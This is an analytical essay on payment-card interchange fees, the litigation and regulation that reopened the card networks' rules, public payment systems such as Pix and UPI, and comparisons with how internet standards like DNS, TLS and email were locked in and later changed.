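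From the 1970s a bank could belong to both Visa and Mastercard, and most large banks did. In the 1990s both networks adopted exclusivity rules that barred member banks from issuing American Express or Discover cards. These rivals could still issue cards themselves, but not through the banks where most people already had accounts. The Green Sheet (2026), a trade magazine, reports that a federal court ruled the bans illegal in 2001.

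The merchants' complaint also mentions a Visa rule against bypassing its network. If the complaint describes the rule correctly, Visa restricted a freedom much like the one the NaBanco judges had counted in Visa's favour.

### Why one shop cannot refuse alone

A business serves a two-sided market when it needs two groups of customers at once and the way it splits the price between them affects how much they use the service. The economists Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole did much to develop this theory in the early 2000s, partly by studying payment cards. Suppose a network needs $1 from each purchase. It can charge the shop and the cardholder 50 cents each, or charge the shop $2 and give the cardholder $1 in rewards. The network keeps $1 either way, but people will use the card more if they get the rewards.

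This works only if shops accept the higher charge. Suppose 60 of a shop's customers each spend $100 a day by card, and the shop keeps $30 of each $100 after paying for the goods. A card payment costs the shop $2.20, and a cash payment would cost it 50 cents to count, guard and take to the bank.

| What happens | Customers kept | Daily profit from them |
|---|---|---|
| The shop accepts cards | 60 | $1,668.00 |
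| It refuses cards alone, and 5 customers go elsewhere | 55 | $1,622.50 |
| All shops refuse cards, and nobody has a reason to leave | 60 | $1,770.00 |

The shop would lose $45.50 a day if it refused cards on its own, but would gain $102 if all shops did. It will keep accepting cards until the fee reaches about $2.96, nearly six times what the card saves it in handling cash. Much of the fee pays for not losing customers to the shop next door, and no shop gains an advantage when they all pay it. Shops that agreed to refuse cards together could also face a competition case themselves.

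Competition between networks can make this worse by pushing interchange fees up. Imagine a bank whose customers spend $1 billion a year on its cards. If Visa sets interchange 0.1 percentage points higher than Mastercard, the bank earns $1 million more a year by issuing Visa cards, and Mastercard has to match the offer or risk losing the bank. According to the Congressional Research Service, networks set these fees to attract issuing banks. A network that cut its fee would gain little, because most shops already accept both brands and couldn't steer customers to the cheaper one.

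Discover learned this around 1999, when it offered merchants lower fees in the hope that they would send it more business. A federal judge found in 2015 that anti-steering rules had defeated the plan and that Discover then raised its prices. (Higher courts overturned the judge's decision against American Express, mainly over how to define the market.)

In Rochet and Tirole's early model, the interchange fee that banks choose is either the best one for society or higher than that, depending on facts about shops and cardholders that are hard to measure.

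### Does the fee pay for something shops need?

Visa says it uses the fee to "balance and grow the payment system for the benefit of all participants". If cardholders had to pay the whole cost of their cards, fewer people would carry them, and shops would lose sales. The Electronic Payments Coalition, an industry group, says interchange also pays for rewards, security and access to credit. In the NaBanco case, Visa pointed to the losses on cardholders who don't pay and to the weeks of free credit before a bill is due. Because banks cover these costs, shops get their money within days and don't have to chase debtors.

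Critics reply that the fee doesn't follow these costs closely. A basic Visa card at $1.61 gives a shop the same guarantee of payment as a Visa Infinite card at $2.40, and much of the difference pays for rewards to the cardholder. Stearns notes that Visa moved from talking about reimbursing costs to talking about balance as computers made payments cheaper and less risky. Frankel, in *The Economic Effects of Interchange Fees*, compares the fee to a sales tax that banks collect. Critics also point out that American banks pay one another's cheques at face value, and that Canada's Interac debit network grew very large without an interchange fee on purchases in shops, though neither cheques nor Interac debit lends the customer money.

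The defenders are right that costs alone can't determine the best fee. Zhu Wang, an economist at the Richmond Fed, argues that it should reflect costs and benefits on both sides, and that a cap based only on banks' costs may be too low or too high. His argument supports having some common fee, but it doesn't show that the networks have chosen the right one, and it does little to justify the anti-steering rules. Networks may be right that premium cardholders spend more, but a shop that could surcharge or refuse premium cards would soon find out whether accepting them was worth the extra 79 cents.

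### How the chip and security standards support the rules

The networks also control the technical standards that shops have to follow. Europay, Mastercard and Visa developed the chip card specification, called EMV after their initials, in the 1990s. EMVCo has managed it since 1999. Six card networks own the company equally: American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa. Banks, shops and manufacturers can join as advisers, but the owners make the decisions.

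A separate body, the Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council, which five networks founded in 2006, writes the rules for protecting card data, known as PCI. It can't punish anyone itself, but the networks require banks to make their merchants comply. According to Electronic Payments International, Visa's rules incorporate outside documents on chips and card security as binding requirements. Visa also makes PCI compliance a condition of its lower interchange rates for the largest retailers.

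The networks moved the United States to chip cards by changing who paid for fraud. Until October 2015, if a criminal copied a card's magnetic stripe and used the copy in a shop, the bank that issued the card usually bore the loss. From that month, if the card had a chip and the shop's terminal could not read it, the loss passed to the shop's bank, which could normally recover the money from the shop under their contract.

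This "liability shift" avoided the problem of the 100 users, who each waited for others to move first. A shop that bought a chip reader escaped the new liability at once, whatever other shops did. The pressure also grew as more shops switched, because criminals with copied cards concentrated on the shops that had not switched. Visa reported that by March 2019 counterfeit fraud at shops that had upgraded was 87 percent lower than in September 2015. The networks brought about the switch without a law, though shops had to buy the terminals.

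Identifiers stored on the chip also limit which networks a shop can use for a payment. Debit cards typically have two, one that works only with the network named on the front and one that allows any network enabled on the card. According to the Congressional Research Service, credit cards may have only the first kind, which leaves the shop no second network to choose. Even with debit cards, a terminal may favour one network if nobody has set it up to choose.

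### Tokens and the record that links them to cards

The token is newer than the chip. It substitutes for the card number when, for example, a customer adds a Visa card to her phone. EMVCo published a specification for tokens in 2014.

1. The phone's wallet service asks Visa for a token.
2. Visa checks with Maya's bank, creates a number that works only on that phone, and records which card it stands for.
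3. When Maya pays, the phone sends the token and a code that is valid once.
4. Visa checks the code, looks up the real card number and sends the request to Maya's bank.

A thief who steals a token from a shop's records can't use it elsewhere, so tokens are safer to store than card numbers. But tokens also change who can handle a payment. Card numbers follow a public ISO standard, and any processor or network can read the first digits to find the right bank. Only the company that keeps the record linking a token to its card number can convert it back, so a shop that wants to send the payment over a rival network needs that company's help. In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Mastercard of withholding this help from competing debit networks on some online payments, and Mastercard agreed to provide it.

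The networks adjust fees to encourage shops to use tokens. From October 2025, an online purchase of $100 with a standard Visa rewards card carried $2.14 in interchange, and a token reduced this by 10 cents. The cardholder's bank bears the discount, not Visa, because the bank receives the interchange. In April 2026 Visa added lower interchange rates for online shops that also send it more data about each purchase, and it charges 0.05 percent for taking part (Complete Merchant Solutions' *Fee Adjustments* (2026)). TabaPay's *Updates to the Visa Digital Commerce Services Fee (VDCF)* reports that another Visa network fee on American online purchases rose that month and will rise again in April 2027.

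Mastercard runs a similar token service and decides what happens to a payment when the customer has deleted the token from their phone. Marqeta's *October 2026 Card Network Articles Under Development* (2026) lists a worldwide change to how Mastercard handles such payments. A shop that uses a network token depends on Mastercard's decision, whereas it could have taken a stored card number to another processor.

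## How courts, legislators and public payment systems reopened the card rules

Merchants have had to change the card networks' rules from outside the networks. In the United States, merchants and the government have mostly gone to court. Europe and Australia capped card fees, and Brazil and India built payment systems that don't need Visa or Mastercard.

### Exclusivity, debit cards and steering

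In 2001 the US Justice Department won the ruling that ended the exclusivity rules. It became final in October 2004, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. MBNA and Citibank, two of the largest card issuers, agreed to issue American Express cards. American Express and Discover sued for the business they had lost, and Visa and Mastercard paid them more than $6 billion to settle.

The market changed less than one might expect from these sums. According to court findings, American Express's share of US credit card spending rose from about 20 percent in 1999 to 26 percent in 2013, while Visa's fell from 47 percent to 45 percent. Shops had little to gain from the ruling because networks that compete for banks tend to raise interchange fees.

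In 1996, Wal-Mart and other retailers sued over the part of the honour-all-cards rule that required shops accepting Visa or Mastercard credit cards to accept their debit cards too. Customers signed for these debit cards, which cost shops much more than debit cards that used a PIN on other networks. In 2003, just before the trial, the networks agreed to pay about $3 billion and to let shops refuse their debit cards while still accepting their credit cards. Few shops did so, because refusing a debit card meant turning away its owner. Debit fees averaged 44 cents per purchase in 2009, according to a Federal Reserve survey.

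The third challenge concerned the anti-steering rules. In 2010 the Justice Department and a group of states sued all three large networks. Visa and Mastercard settled by agreeing to let shops offer discounts for cheaper cards, but American Express fought the case and won in the Supreme Court in 2018, by five votes to four (*Ohio v. American Express*). The states had proved that American Express raised its merchant fees 20 times between 2005 and 2010. The majority held that this was not enough, because a card network sells one transaction to a shop and a cardholder together. The states therefore had to show harm across both sides, such as a higher combined price or fewer card payments, but card spending had grown.

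If a network charges shops 50 cents more on a $100 purchase and adds 50 cents to the cardholder's rewards, the shop pays more, but the price of the transaction has not changed under the Court's test. The test fits the economics of two-sided markets reasonably well, but it leaves out people who pay in cash. They are on neither side of the card transaction, yet they pay more if the shop raises its prices for everyone.

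### The merchant case that began in 2005

Photos Etc. Corp. and other merchants filed a class action in Connecticut, and the courts combined it with similar cases in Brooklyn, according to the *Superseding and Amended Class Settlement Agreement* (2026). The merchants accused Visa, Mastercard and large banks of fixing interchange fees and using the network rules to protect those fees. The networks agreed to settle in 2012, and a judge approved the deal in December 2013.

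An appeals court overturned the settlement in 2016. The main ground, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Proposed Visa/Mastercard Interchange Fee Settlement* (2024), was that the same lawyers had represented both merchants who wanted money for past fees and merchants who would have to live with the rules afterwards. Lawyers with that conflict can give up changes to the rules in return for a larger payment. The case then split into one class seeking damages and another seeking changes to the rules.

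The damages class settled for about $5.5 billion, which a judge approved in 2019 and the appeals court upheld in March 2023. By 30 June 2026 the administrator had paid out only $418.9 million and still held $5.17 billion, according to *Visa-mastercard payouts inch forward* (Dautner, 2026). A court-appointed official had more than 40,000 disputed submissions to examine, many from different filers claiming the same business. Large merchants that sued separately did better. Visa alone paid $4.2 billion in settlements between October 2023 and March 2026, according to Payments Dive.

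The class seeking new rules has taken longer to settle. In June 2024 Judge Margo Brodie rejected a settlement valued at $30 billion because it would have left fees above the level she would expect without an antitrust violation and kept the honour-all-cards rule. The parties announced a new settlement in November 2025, and Judge Brian Cogan gave it preliminary approval on 9 June 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *Visa, Mastercard US$38 billion swipe fee settlement wins U.S. judge's approval* and Visa (2026) set out the terms.

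| | Deal rejected in 2024 | Deal before the court in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the average credit card rate | 0.07 percentage points over five years | 0.1 percentage points for five years |
| Standard consumer cards | No separate cap | At most 1.25 percent for eight years |
| Refusing some kinds of card | Not allowed | Shops may refuse commercial, premium consumer or standard consumer cards |
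| Refusing one bank's cards | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Surcharges | Some new freedom | More, even for a shop that doesn't surcharge other networks |
| Estimated savings on fees | $30 billion | $38 billion by 2031 |

The cut in rates is small. Visa and Mastercard credit card fees came to $118.8 billion in 2025 at an average of 2.36 percent, which implies about $5 trillion of spending. A cut of 0.1 percentage points would save merchants about $5 billion a year, less than the $7.6 billion by which the fees grew between 2024 and 2025.

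Joseph Stiglitz and Keith Leffler, economists hired by the merchants' lawyers, estimated the total benefit at $224 billion. Most of that comes from the new rules on accepting and surcharging cards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Visa, Mastercard to Cut Fees, Let Retailers Reject Certain Cards*, so the benefit depends on shops using their new rights.

Many shops would lose money by refusing premium cards. A shop that keeps $30 of each $100 sale after paying for the goods makes $552 from 20 customers who each spend $100 on a premium card, if each payment costs the shop $2.40. If it refuses premium cards and all 20 switch to standard cards at $1.25, it makes $575. But if just one of them goes to another shop instead, it makes only $546.25. A discount store that keeps only $10 of each $100 could lose two of the 20 and still come out ahead, so the right to refuse premium cards is worth most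 to shops with thin margins.

Judge Cogan thought the end of the honour-all-cards rule was arguably the main relief in the deal, according to Payments Dive. He called a merchant's decision to keep accepting every card "a sign of competition". This is unconvincing if the merchant accepts premium cards only because it would otherwise lose customers to competitors. He was more convincing about the difficulty of going to trial, where the merchants would have to prove that the rules harmed competition in the whole market, which is hard after the American Express decision. On 30 September 2026 another federal judge dismissed a long-running class action over the networks' rules on cash machine fees (Law360's *Visa, Mastercard Get ATM Fee Antitrust Case Tossed*).

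Large retailers object that the networks would still set the fees for all banks, and that shops still could not refuse the cards of a single expensive bank. The deal "locks in Visa's and Mastercard's dominant position", according to a filing quoted by the retailers' trade association, RILA (2026). Merchants would also give up the right to challenge the pricing in court, which matters more than the size of the fee cut because lawsuits have been American merchants' main source of leverage.

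Cogan wanted to learn whether the complaints were widespread or came from "a vocal minority". The court received more than a thousand objections from a class of over 12 million merchants, or fewer than one in 10,000. But most small shops ignore legal notices, and the objectors include Walmart and the National Retail Federation. Cogan announced no decision at the final hearing on 16 November 2026, according to Radar Digital's *Visa and Mastercard back US$ 38 billion settlement*. The case could go to trial in 2027 if he rejects the settlement, and the convenience stores' association has promised to appeal if he approves it.

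### Fee caps and where the money went

Congress intervened more directly in debit cards with the Durbin amendment of 2010, which requires the Federal Reserve to keep debit interchange fees "reasonable and proportional" to what a payment costs the bank. The Fed first proposed a cap of 12 cents. After heavy lobbying it settled on 21 cents plus 0.05 percent of the purchase, according to Courthouse News. The cap took effect in October 2011 and applies to banks with at least $10 billion in assets. The Fed's rules also require every debit card to work on at least two unrelated networks, so that shops can choose the cheaper one.

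The cap roughly halved the average fee large banks received, but some shops paid more. Visa had offered a discount on small purchases, which made the fee on a $2 coffee about 7 cents. Once the law allowed 21 cents, the networks dropped such discounts and charged the maximum.

Vladimir Mukharlyamov and Natasha Sarin compared banks with more and less than $10 billion in assets and estimated that the cap cost large banks about $6.5 billion a year. The banks recovered around 42 percent of this from their customers, mostly through higher account fees and fewer free accounts.

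It is harder to tell whether shoppers gained. In a Richmond Fed survey by Zhu Wang and colleagues, about 1 percent of merchants had cut their prices after the cap and 22 percent had raised them. Robert Shapiro, in a 2013 study commissioned by the National Retail Federation, concluded that consumers received over two-thirds of the savings, but he based this on how shops usually respond to lower costs. A saving of 20 cents on a $40 purchase is 0.5 percent of the price, and ordinary price changes easily hide a difference that small. Bank associations have told an appeals court that only merchants benefited (Orrick 2026), but this evidence is too weak to support that claim.

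The cap also did not cover credit cards, which gave banks a reason to promote them. According to the Merchants Payments Coalition, a retailers' group, Visa and Mastercard swipe fees rose from $25.6 billion in 2009 to $118.8 billion in 2025. Most of the increase probably came from greater card use. If the average rate was about 2 percent in 2009, it has since risen by less than a fifth, while spending on the cards has almost quadrupled.

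The debit cap is now in doubt because merchants who think it is too high have challenged it in court. Corner Post, a truck stop in North Dakota, sued in 2021, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the suit was not too late. On 6 August 2025 a federal judge found that the Fed had let banks recover costs, such as fraud prevention, that Congress had not allowed. He struck down the whole regulation, including the rules on choice of network, but suspended his order during the appeal so that debit fees would not go unregulated (Cooley, *District Court Vacates Regulation II's Debit Card Interchange Fee Standard*, 2025). On 26 October 2026 the appeals court for the region agreed that the Fed must rewrite the cap (Law360, *8th Circ. Says Fed Must Rewrite Debit Swipe-Fee Cap*).

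A federal judge in Kentucky had reached the opposite conclusion in a similar case, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). A different appeals court was due to hear that challenge in October 2026. If that court sides with the Fed, the disagreement could bring the cap before the Supreme Court. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo have the most to lose because they issue the most heavily used debit cards (Pizzolato, 2026, *Debit fee battle 'huge looming threat' to large retail banks*).

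The rule on choice of network affects power more than the cap does, but it has been hard to enforce. In September 2024 the Justice Department sued Visa, alleging that its contracts penalise merchants and banks that send debit payments over rival networks. Visa denies this.

State law has been less successful. Illinois passed a law in 2024 that bans interchange on the tax and tip portions of a bill. Federal bank regulators responded with rules that override it. In May 2026 an appeals court sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new rules (Dautner (2026), in *Appeals court remands Illinois card fee case*), and in September a judge barred Illinois from enforcing the law against federal credit unions (Sanneh (2026), in *Judge adds credit unions to Illinois swipe fee injunction*).

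The European Union went further than the United States. Since December 2015 it has capped interchange on consumer cards at 0.2 percent for debit and 0.3 percent for credit. It also restricted the honour-all-cards rule and banned rules against steering. On a $100 purchase, the credit cap limits interchange to 30 cents, compared with $1.75 for the ordinary rewards card in the American example. A 2020 study for the European Commission estimated that shops saved more than €1 billion a year, but it assumed rather than measured the share that reached consumers.

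The banks and processors that serve shops kept some of the savings. In 2021 the UK's Payment Systems Regulator found that they had passed on little or nothing to small and medium-sized merchants. The caps also do not cover the networks' own fees. In 2025 the same regulator reported that Visa and Mastercard had raised these by at least 25 percent in real terms since 2017, which cost British businesses at least £170 million a year. When Britain left the EU's rules, the networks also raised interchange on online purchases between Britain and the EU from 0.2 to 1.15 percent for debit cards and from 0.3 to 1.5 percent for credit cards. This fivefold increase within about a year of the cap's removal suggests that the cap had kept fees low and that competition had done little to restrain them.

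Australia has the longest record. In 2003 its central bank, the Reserve Bank, cut average credit card interchange from about 0.95 percent to 0.55 percent and let shops add surcharges. Banks responded by raising annual fees and reducing rewards. They also began issuing American Express cards alongside their Visa and Mastercard ones, because the cap did not cover American Express. The Reserve Bank extended the cap to these cards in 2017.

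In July 2025 the Reserve Bank proposed to lower the maximum credit card rate from 0.8 to 0.3 percent and to end surcharges on Visa, Mastercard and the local debit network. Surcharges no longer steered customers toward cheaper ways to pay, because many shops charged the same percentage for every card and few customers still carried cash. Customers were paying an estimated A$1.2 billion a year in surcharges. American merchants are now fighting for the right to surcharge, which Australia proposed to abolish after more than 20 years. That right has little use once the law has made every card cheap to accept.

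### Pix and UPI

A cap leaves the network in place and obliges regulators to follow the money as it moves. Brazil's central bank chose to build a competitor. It launched Pix in November 2020, and a purchase works like this:

1. The shop shows a QR code that contains the amount and a key, such as a phone or tax number, which stands for its bank account.
2. The customer scans the code in her own bank's app and approves the payment.
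3. Her bank finds the shop's account in a directory that the central bank keeps.
4. The central bank moves the money from her bank to the shop's bank, and the shop has it within seconds.

Pix has no interchange because Brazil's central bank never created a fee for the customer's bank. People pay nothing to use Pix. Shops pay their own bank, and the Bank for International Settlements found in 2022 that this fee averaged 0.22 percent of the transaction, against 1.1 percent for debit cards and 2.2 percent for credit cards.

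Brazil's central bank required every bank and payment company with more than 500,000 customer accounts to join Pix. The system could therefore reach nearly every bank account in the country on its first day, without having to win over first adopters. The US Federal Reserve launched its own instant payment system, FedNow, in July 2023 but let banks choose whether to join. In 2024, FedNow carried fewer than 2 million payments and Pix carried more than 63 billion. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the mandate, because FedNow has no consumer app or shop codes. But American banks also had little reason to offer customers a free substitute for their own cards.

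India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI), launched in 2016, also lets customers pay from any bank account through a phone app. It relied more on rules for shops than on an order to banks. From January 2020 the government banned merchant fees on UPI payments and required larger businesses to accept them. UPI handled about 172 billion payments in 2024 and passed 20 billion a month in August 2025. Because banks and apps earn almost nothing from these payments, the government pays them a subsidy.

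| | Pix | UPI | Digital euro (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Brazil's central bank | A non-profit company owned by banks | The European Central Bank and national central banks |
| Who must take part | Banks and payment companies with over 500,000 accounts | Larger businesses must accept it | Banks must offer it and most shops accept it, under the draft law |
| Cost to shops | About 0.2 percent | Nothing on ordinary payments | Limited by law |
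| Payments in 2024 | Over 63 billion | About 172 billion | None |

Neither system has replaced credit cards. Pix took business mainly from cash, bank transfers and debit cards, and credit card spending in Brazil kept growing, because Pix itself doesn't lend money. Since 2022, customers in India have been able to link credit cards from RuPay, the domestic card network, to UPI. Shops pay a fee on larger purchases made this way, although UPI was built without such a fee.

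### Who controls the second network?

Brazil's central bank writes the rules of Pix, operates the system and supervises the banks and companies that compete with it. In June 2020, five months before Pix opened, WhatsApp launched payments in Brazil using Visa and Mastercard cards. The central bank suspended the service within days, saying it needed to assess the risks to competition, and allowed it in March 2021, when Pix was already well established. The concern had some basis, since most Brazilians used WhatsApp, but a body that runs one payment system should not be the only judge of its rivals. In July 2025 the US government opened a trade investigation that covers Brazil's treatment of foreign payment companies.

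UPI's operator in India has less power than it appears to. Customers use UPI through apps, and two of them, Google Pay and the Walmart-controlled PhonePe, handle more than 80 percent of payments. In 2020 the operator announced that no app could handle more than 30 percent, but it has repeatedly postponed the limit, most recently to the end of 2026. Enforcing it would mean turning hundreds of millions of customers away from apps they chose. So even on a public network with free access, private companies can gain power by controlling the apps people use to pay.

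Still, the people who run these systems are easier to hold to account than the card networks were. Brazilians can vote for a government that will change the central bank's rules, although the bank has had formal autonomy since 2021, and merchants who dislike Pix can still accept cards. Pix has also given shops a cheap way to be paid by people who aren't carrying a card, which neither the 2003 settlement nor the European caps did.

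The euro area wants a second network partly for political reasons. Thirteen of its countries have no domestic card network, so their card payments depend on foreign companies, mainly Visa and Mastercard. The digital euro would be money that the European Central Bank (ECB) issues directly. People could hold it through their banks, up to a limit, and spend it in shops, online or offline.

In October 2025 the ECB moved the project into its next phase, with a pilot planned for 2027 and a possible launch in 2029 if the EU adopted the necessary law during 2026. The ECB estimated the cost at €1.3 billion before launch and about €320 million a year afterwards. EU governments agreed on their version of the law in December 2025, and the European Parliament backed the project in a non-binding resolution in February 2026.

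Banks object that they would have to pay for much of the digital euro system and could lose deposits to it. Fernando Navarrete, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the draft, proposed allowing the online version only if no private European system emerged. Several large banks already have a candidate, Wero, which moves money directly between accounts. If Wero succeeded, Europe would depend less on American networks, but the banks that receive interchange today would own the new system and could set its fees.

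## What made some choices reversible

The table compares the four cases. Its payment card column covers only the United States. The years run from when a choice took effect to the first change that affected a large share of users, so different start or end dates would give different figures.

| | DNS root | TCP/IP | Email | Payment cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was locked in | US government approval for every change to the root zone | Trust in what each machine and network states about itself, with no encryption | No check on the From line | A common interchange fee, and rules that stop shops refusing or surcharging expensive cards |
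| Who held power before | The Commerce Department | Every network between two computers | Anyone who could send mail | Visa, Mastercard and the banks that issue cards |
| Years until reopening | 18 (1998 to 2016) | 34 (1983 to 2017, when most desktop browsing used HTTPS) | 32 (1982 to 2014, when Yahoo changed its policy) | 40 (1971 to 2011, when the debit cap began) |
| What forced it | The Snowden disclosures, and a contract with an end date | Large websites' reaction to surveillance, then pressure from browser makers | Phishing, and providers with enough mailboxes to act alone | Congress, after years of complaints from merchants |
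| Kind of reopening | Change of decider | Change of power in practice (the rules of TCP/IP stayed the same) | Change of rule and of power in practice | Change of rule |
| Who held power afterwards | ICANN and Verisign, under US law | Browser makers and certificate authorities | Google, Microsoft and Yahoo | Visa and Mastercard, with lower debit fees for large banks |

Reopening a choice did not usually spread power more widely. HTTPS and sender checks moved control from many networks and senders to a few companies, though they also made most users safer. In the DNS and card cases, the organisations that ran the system before the change still run it.

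### Testing six explanations

The DNS handover is good evidence that an end date makes a decision easier to reverse. The contract would lapse without further action, so opponents had to stop the handover in Congress or in court before midnight on 30 September 2016. But an end date helps only when whoever can extend the arrangement no longer wants to. The US government had also planned to withdraw by September 2000, and it extended its agreements instead.

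Outside legal authority has a mixed record too. It capped card fees, which merchants had failed to do by bargaining, but it was less effective for IPv6. Thaler (2017), in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, a guide from the Internet Architecture Board, reports that Belgium and Singapore ordered private companies to support IPv6, and that South Korea and Japan offered tax incentives. Few of these measures did much to increase its use. A regulator can easily find and supervise two card networks, but IPv6 depends on network operators, website owners and equipment makers in many countries.

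A choice is easier to reverse when few participants are involved and none of them stands to lose. The Defense Department could end NCP in 1983 because the network had only a few hundred computers. There are only 12 root server operators, but eight years after they proposed a governance model, there is still no procedure for removing one. Each operator would have to accept that it might be removed.

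A choice can sometimes be reversed even when it affects a large number of systems. Some DNS servers failed when a query used EDNS, an extension that allows longer replies. Resolver software retried without it, which let the faulty servers stay in use. In February 2019 the makers of the main resolver programs jointly removed this workaround. Thomson and Pauly (2021), in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*, report that a small number of servers, and the names they served, became unreachable for most people. They think the change was possible because most resolvers and servers already used EDNS, and that it still took an enormous effort. The change affected servers all over the world, but relatively few software makers and resolver operators had to agree on it.

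American shops bought chip terminals because a shop that had one immediately escaped liability for counterfeit cards. Explicit Congestion Notification, which lets routers warn of congestion, spread without such a reward for moving first. A web server gains nothing from supporting it unless visitors' computers request it and routers on the path take part, and in its early years it made some home routers crash. In the late 2000s, Linux and Windows servers began to accept the feature whenever a client asked for it, without asking for it themselves. This carried almost no risk, and server owners had to do nothing. According to Thaler, support among the million most popular websites rose from almost nothing in 2008 to 65 percent in late 2014, though many mobile carriers still erased the warnings on the way. A harmless default can therefore replace an incentive, but only in the part of the system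 that the software maker controls.

Running old and new side by side worked well for the root key, because resolvers could pick up the new key while the old one was still signing. The old key also had a set date to stop signing. IPv6 has run beside IPv4 for decades, with no end date for IPv4, and has reached only about half of users. Thaler explains that a long overlap can backfire because everyone has to run two systems and the old one may keep spreading, which makes it harder to remove. Engineers also kept finding ways to stretch IPv4, such as letting many customers share one address, which weakened the case for leaving it.

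Pix is the best example of what a rival system can do. It gave Brazilian shops a cheap alternative to cards without changing any of the card networks' rules. Brazil's central bank required large banks to join, so Pix reached nearly everyone from the first day and did not have to compete for the banks' support. The alternative DNS roots were also rivals, but hardly anyone could reach the names they sold. The ruling that let American banks issue American Express and Discover cards gave shops little, because card networks competed for banks by offering them higher fees, which shops paid.

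None of the six explanations fits every case. Another fits more of them: choices could be reversed when someone had the power to make it hard for everyone else not to change. The Defense Department could switch off NCP, browser makers could put warnings on unencrypted pages, and mailbox providers could refuse mail. Card networks could shift the cost of fraud, and Brazil's central bank could give banks an order. The DNS handover is an exception, since users had nothing to change. If this explanation is right, it also explains why reopening a choice so seldom spreads power. Those who can force a change are usually powerful already, and often gain more power from it. But the explanation was drawn from these same cases, so it needs testing on others.

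### What four cases cannot settle

There are more explanations than cases, so several could fit by luck. The sample is also biased toward long, public fights, such as those over the DNS root and card fees, because people write about them. It leaves out standards that changed quietly within a year and those whose governance choices nobody has challenged. The cases are not independent either, since Google had a large part in HTTPS, QUIC and the bulk-sender rules.

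We can't rerun history to see whether a different choice would have changed the outcome. Even if the 2012 contract had had no end date, the Snowden disclosures might have ended the American role. Comparisons between countries, such as those of card fees in Europe and the United States, come closest to an experiment, but the places compared differ in many other ways. Engineers' advice has a similar weakness. Thaler's guide describes its case studies as a sampling "sufficient to justify the conclusions", which is a weaker test than looking for cases that contradict them.

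### Designing for later disputes

*Tussle in Cyberspace* (Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues, 2002) observes that the parties who make up the internet have conflicting interests and will each push for their own. David Clark, whose 1988 list of goals had left out security, and his three co-authors call this contest a "tussle". They advise designers to accept that it will continue and to build systems that allow different outcomes in different places.

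"Tussle in Cyberspace" recommends separating functions that people will fight over from functions that they won't. Its example of a failure is the domain name, which identifies a machine and also works as a brand. Many people have gone to court over names as brands, which few would do over machine identifiers. Because one name does both jobs, trademark owners had a strong interest in the root zone and resisted new top-level domains. If brands had had their own directory, naming machines might have stayed an uncontroversial technical matter. The paper also recommends giving users a choice wherever interests conflict, since a provider behaves better if its customers can leave.

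The rules fit the cases fairly well in hindsight but are harder to follow in advance. Designers have to guess what people will fight over, and in 1994 Postel thought new top-level domains were extremely unlikely. Separation also achieves little if people cannot realistically use it. American shops have been able to accept Visa's credit cards without its debit cards since the 2003 settlement, but few have done so.

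According to Thaler's guide, a good plan for changing a standard describes what people already use, who bears the burden and who benefits, the phases, how to measure progress, what to do if the change fails and how to tell everyone affected. The guide also warns that wishful thinking can distort any analysis of other people's incentives.

On World IPv6 Day, 8 June 2011, Google, Facebook, Yahoo and many other sites turned on IPv6 for one day. The Internet Society, a non-profit, coordinated the event. Because competitors moved together, none risked losing customers to the others if IPv6 failed for some users. They planned to switch it off at the end of the day, but some found no problems and left it on. A year later, companies turned it on permanently, and large internet providers aimed to enable it for at least 1 percent of their users.

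### Why unused options stop working

A designer can leave room for changes and later find that nobody can use it. This happened to TLS, the encryption layer under HTTPS. Up to TLS 1.2, a browser sent the highest version it supported, and the server had to answer with the highest version both supported. But some servers and middleboxes broke off the connection when they met an unfamiliar version number. For TLS 1.3, the engineers left the old version field alone and put the real list of versions elsewhere in the message. *Low-Power IoT Communication Security* (2020) reports that they also disguised the new protocol as a resumed TLS 1.2 connection, with fake messages. In trials, firewalls had caused failed connections and led to blocked addresses.

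Thomson and Pauly list similar cases. In 1981 the designers of IP set aside some addresses for future use, and about 268 million of them, a sixteenth of all IPv4 addresses, are still unusable despite the shortage. DNS programs used to mishandle new types of record, so the designers of SPF put its list of permitted servers in a general-purpose text record. Email headers have been much easier to extend. New header lines appear all the time, so mail software has to ignore the ones it does not know, and engineers could add DKIM signatures without breaking anything. Thomson and Pauly conclude that people can rely on an extension point only if they keep using it.

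Google's engineers found a way to imitate regular use. Benjamin (2020), in *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility*, describes it:

1. The IETF reserves meaningless values, 16 of them for most of the lists that a browser sends when it opens a TLS connection.
2. The browser picks one at random and adds it to, say, its list of encryption methods.
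3. A correct server ignores the unknown value and chooses a method it knows.
4. A faulty server rejects the connection, so its maker learns of the fault before many copies are in use.

The choice is random so that server makers have to tolerate every unknown value and cannot simply write an exception for one.

The evidence that sending random values works is encouraging but thin. Thomson and Pauly report that it has revealed faults in some TLS software, but that its value "isn't proven more generally". *The Era of TLS 1.3* (2019) found the random values in 56.7 percent of connections where the client listed the versions it supported, which shows wide adoption but doesn't measure the effect. A more useful test came in April 2024, when Chrome began offering a quantum-resistant method of agreeing keys. Chrome had been sending random values for years, so servers were used to unknown values. The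 failures that people reported came mostly from the length of the opening message, which no longer fitted in one packet, and servers had rarely had to handle such long ones.

Random values guard only against accidental blocking of unfamiliar traffic. Thomson and Pauly do not cover equipment whose owner blocks such traffic on purpose, and no technique of this kind would make a card network accept a rule that it opposes. In *The Internet of Physical AI Agents*, Morabito and Tatipamula (2026) fear both accidental and deliberate lock-in for AI agents. They use the term "agentic ossification" for the risk that companies will fix the rules for identity and communication too early or keep them proprietary.

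### Replacing signatures before quantum computers arrive

Replacing today's digital signatures is now a large test of this advice. Most signatures use RSA or ECDSA, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out the private key for either from the public key. The computer's owner could then forge a website's certificate, a DNS answer, a DKIM signature or an RPKI record. Every standard that relies on these signatures will have to change. NIST, the US standards agency, has approved replacements, including ML-DSA and SLH-DSA.

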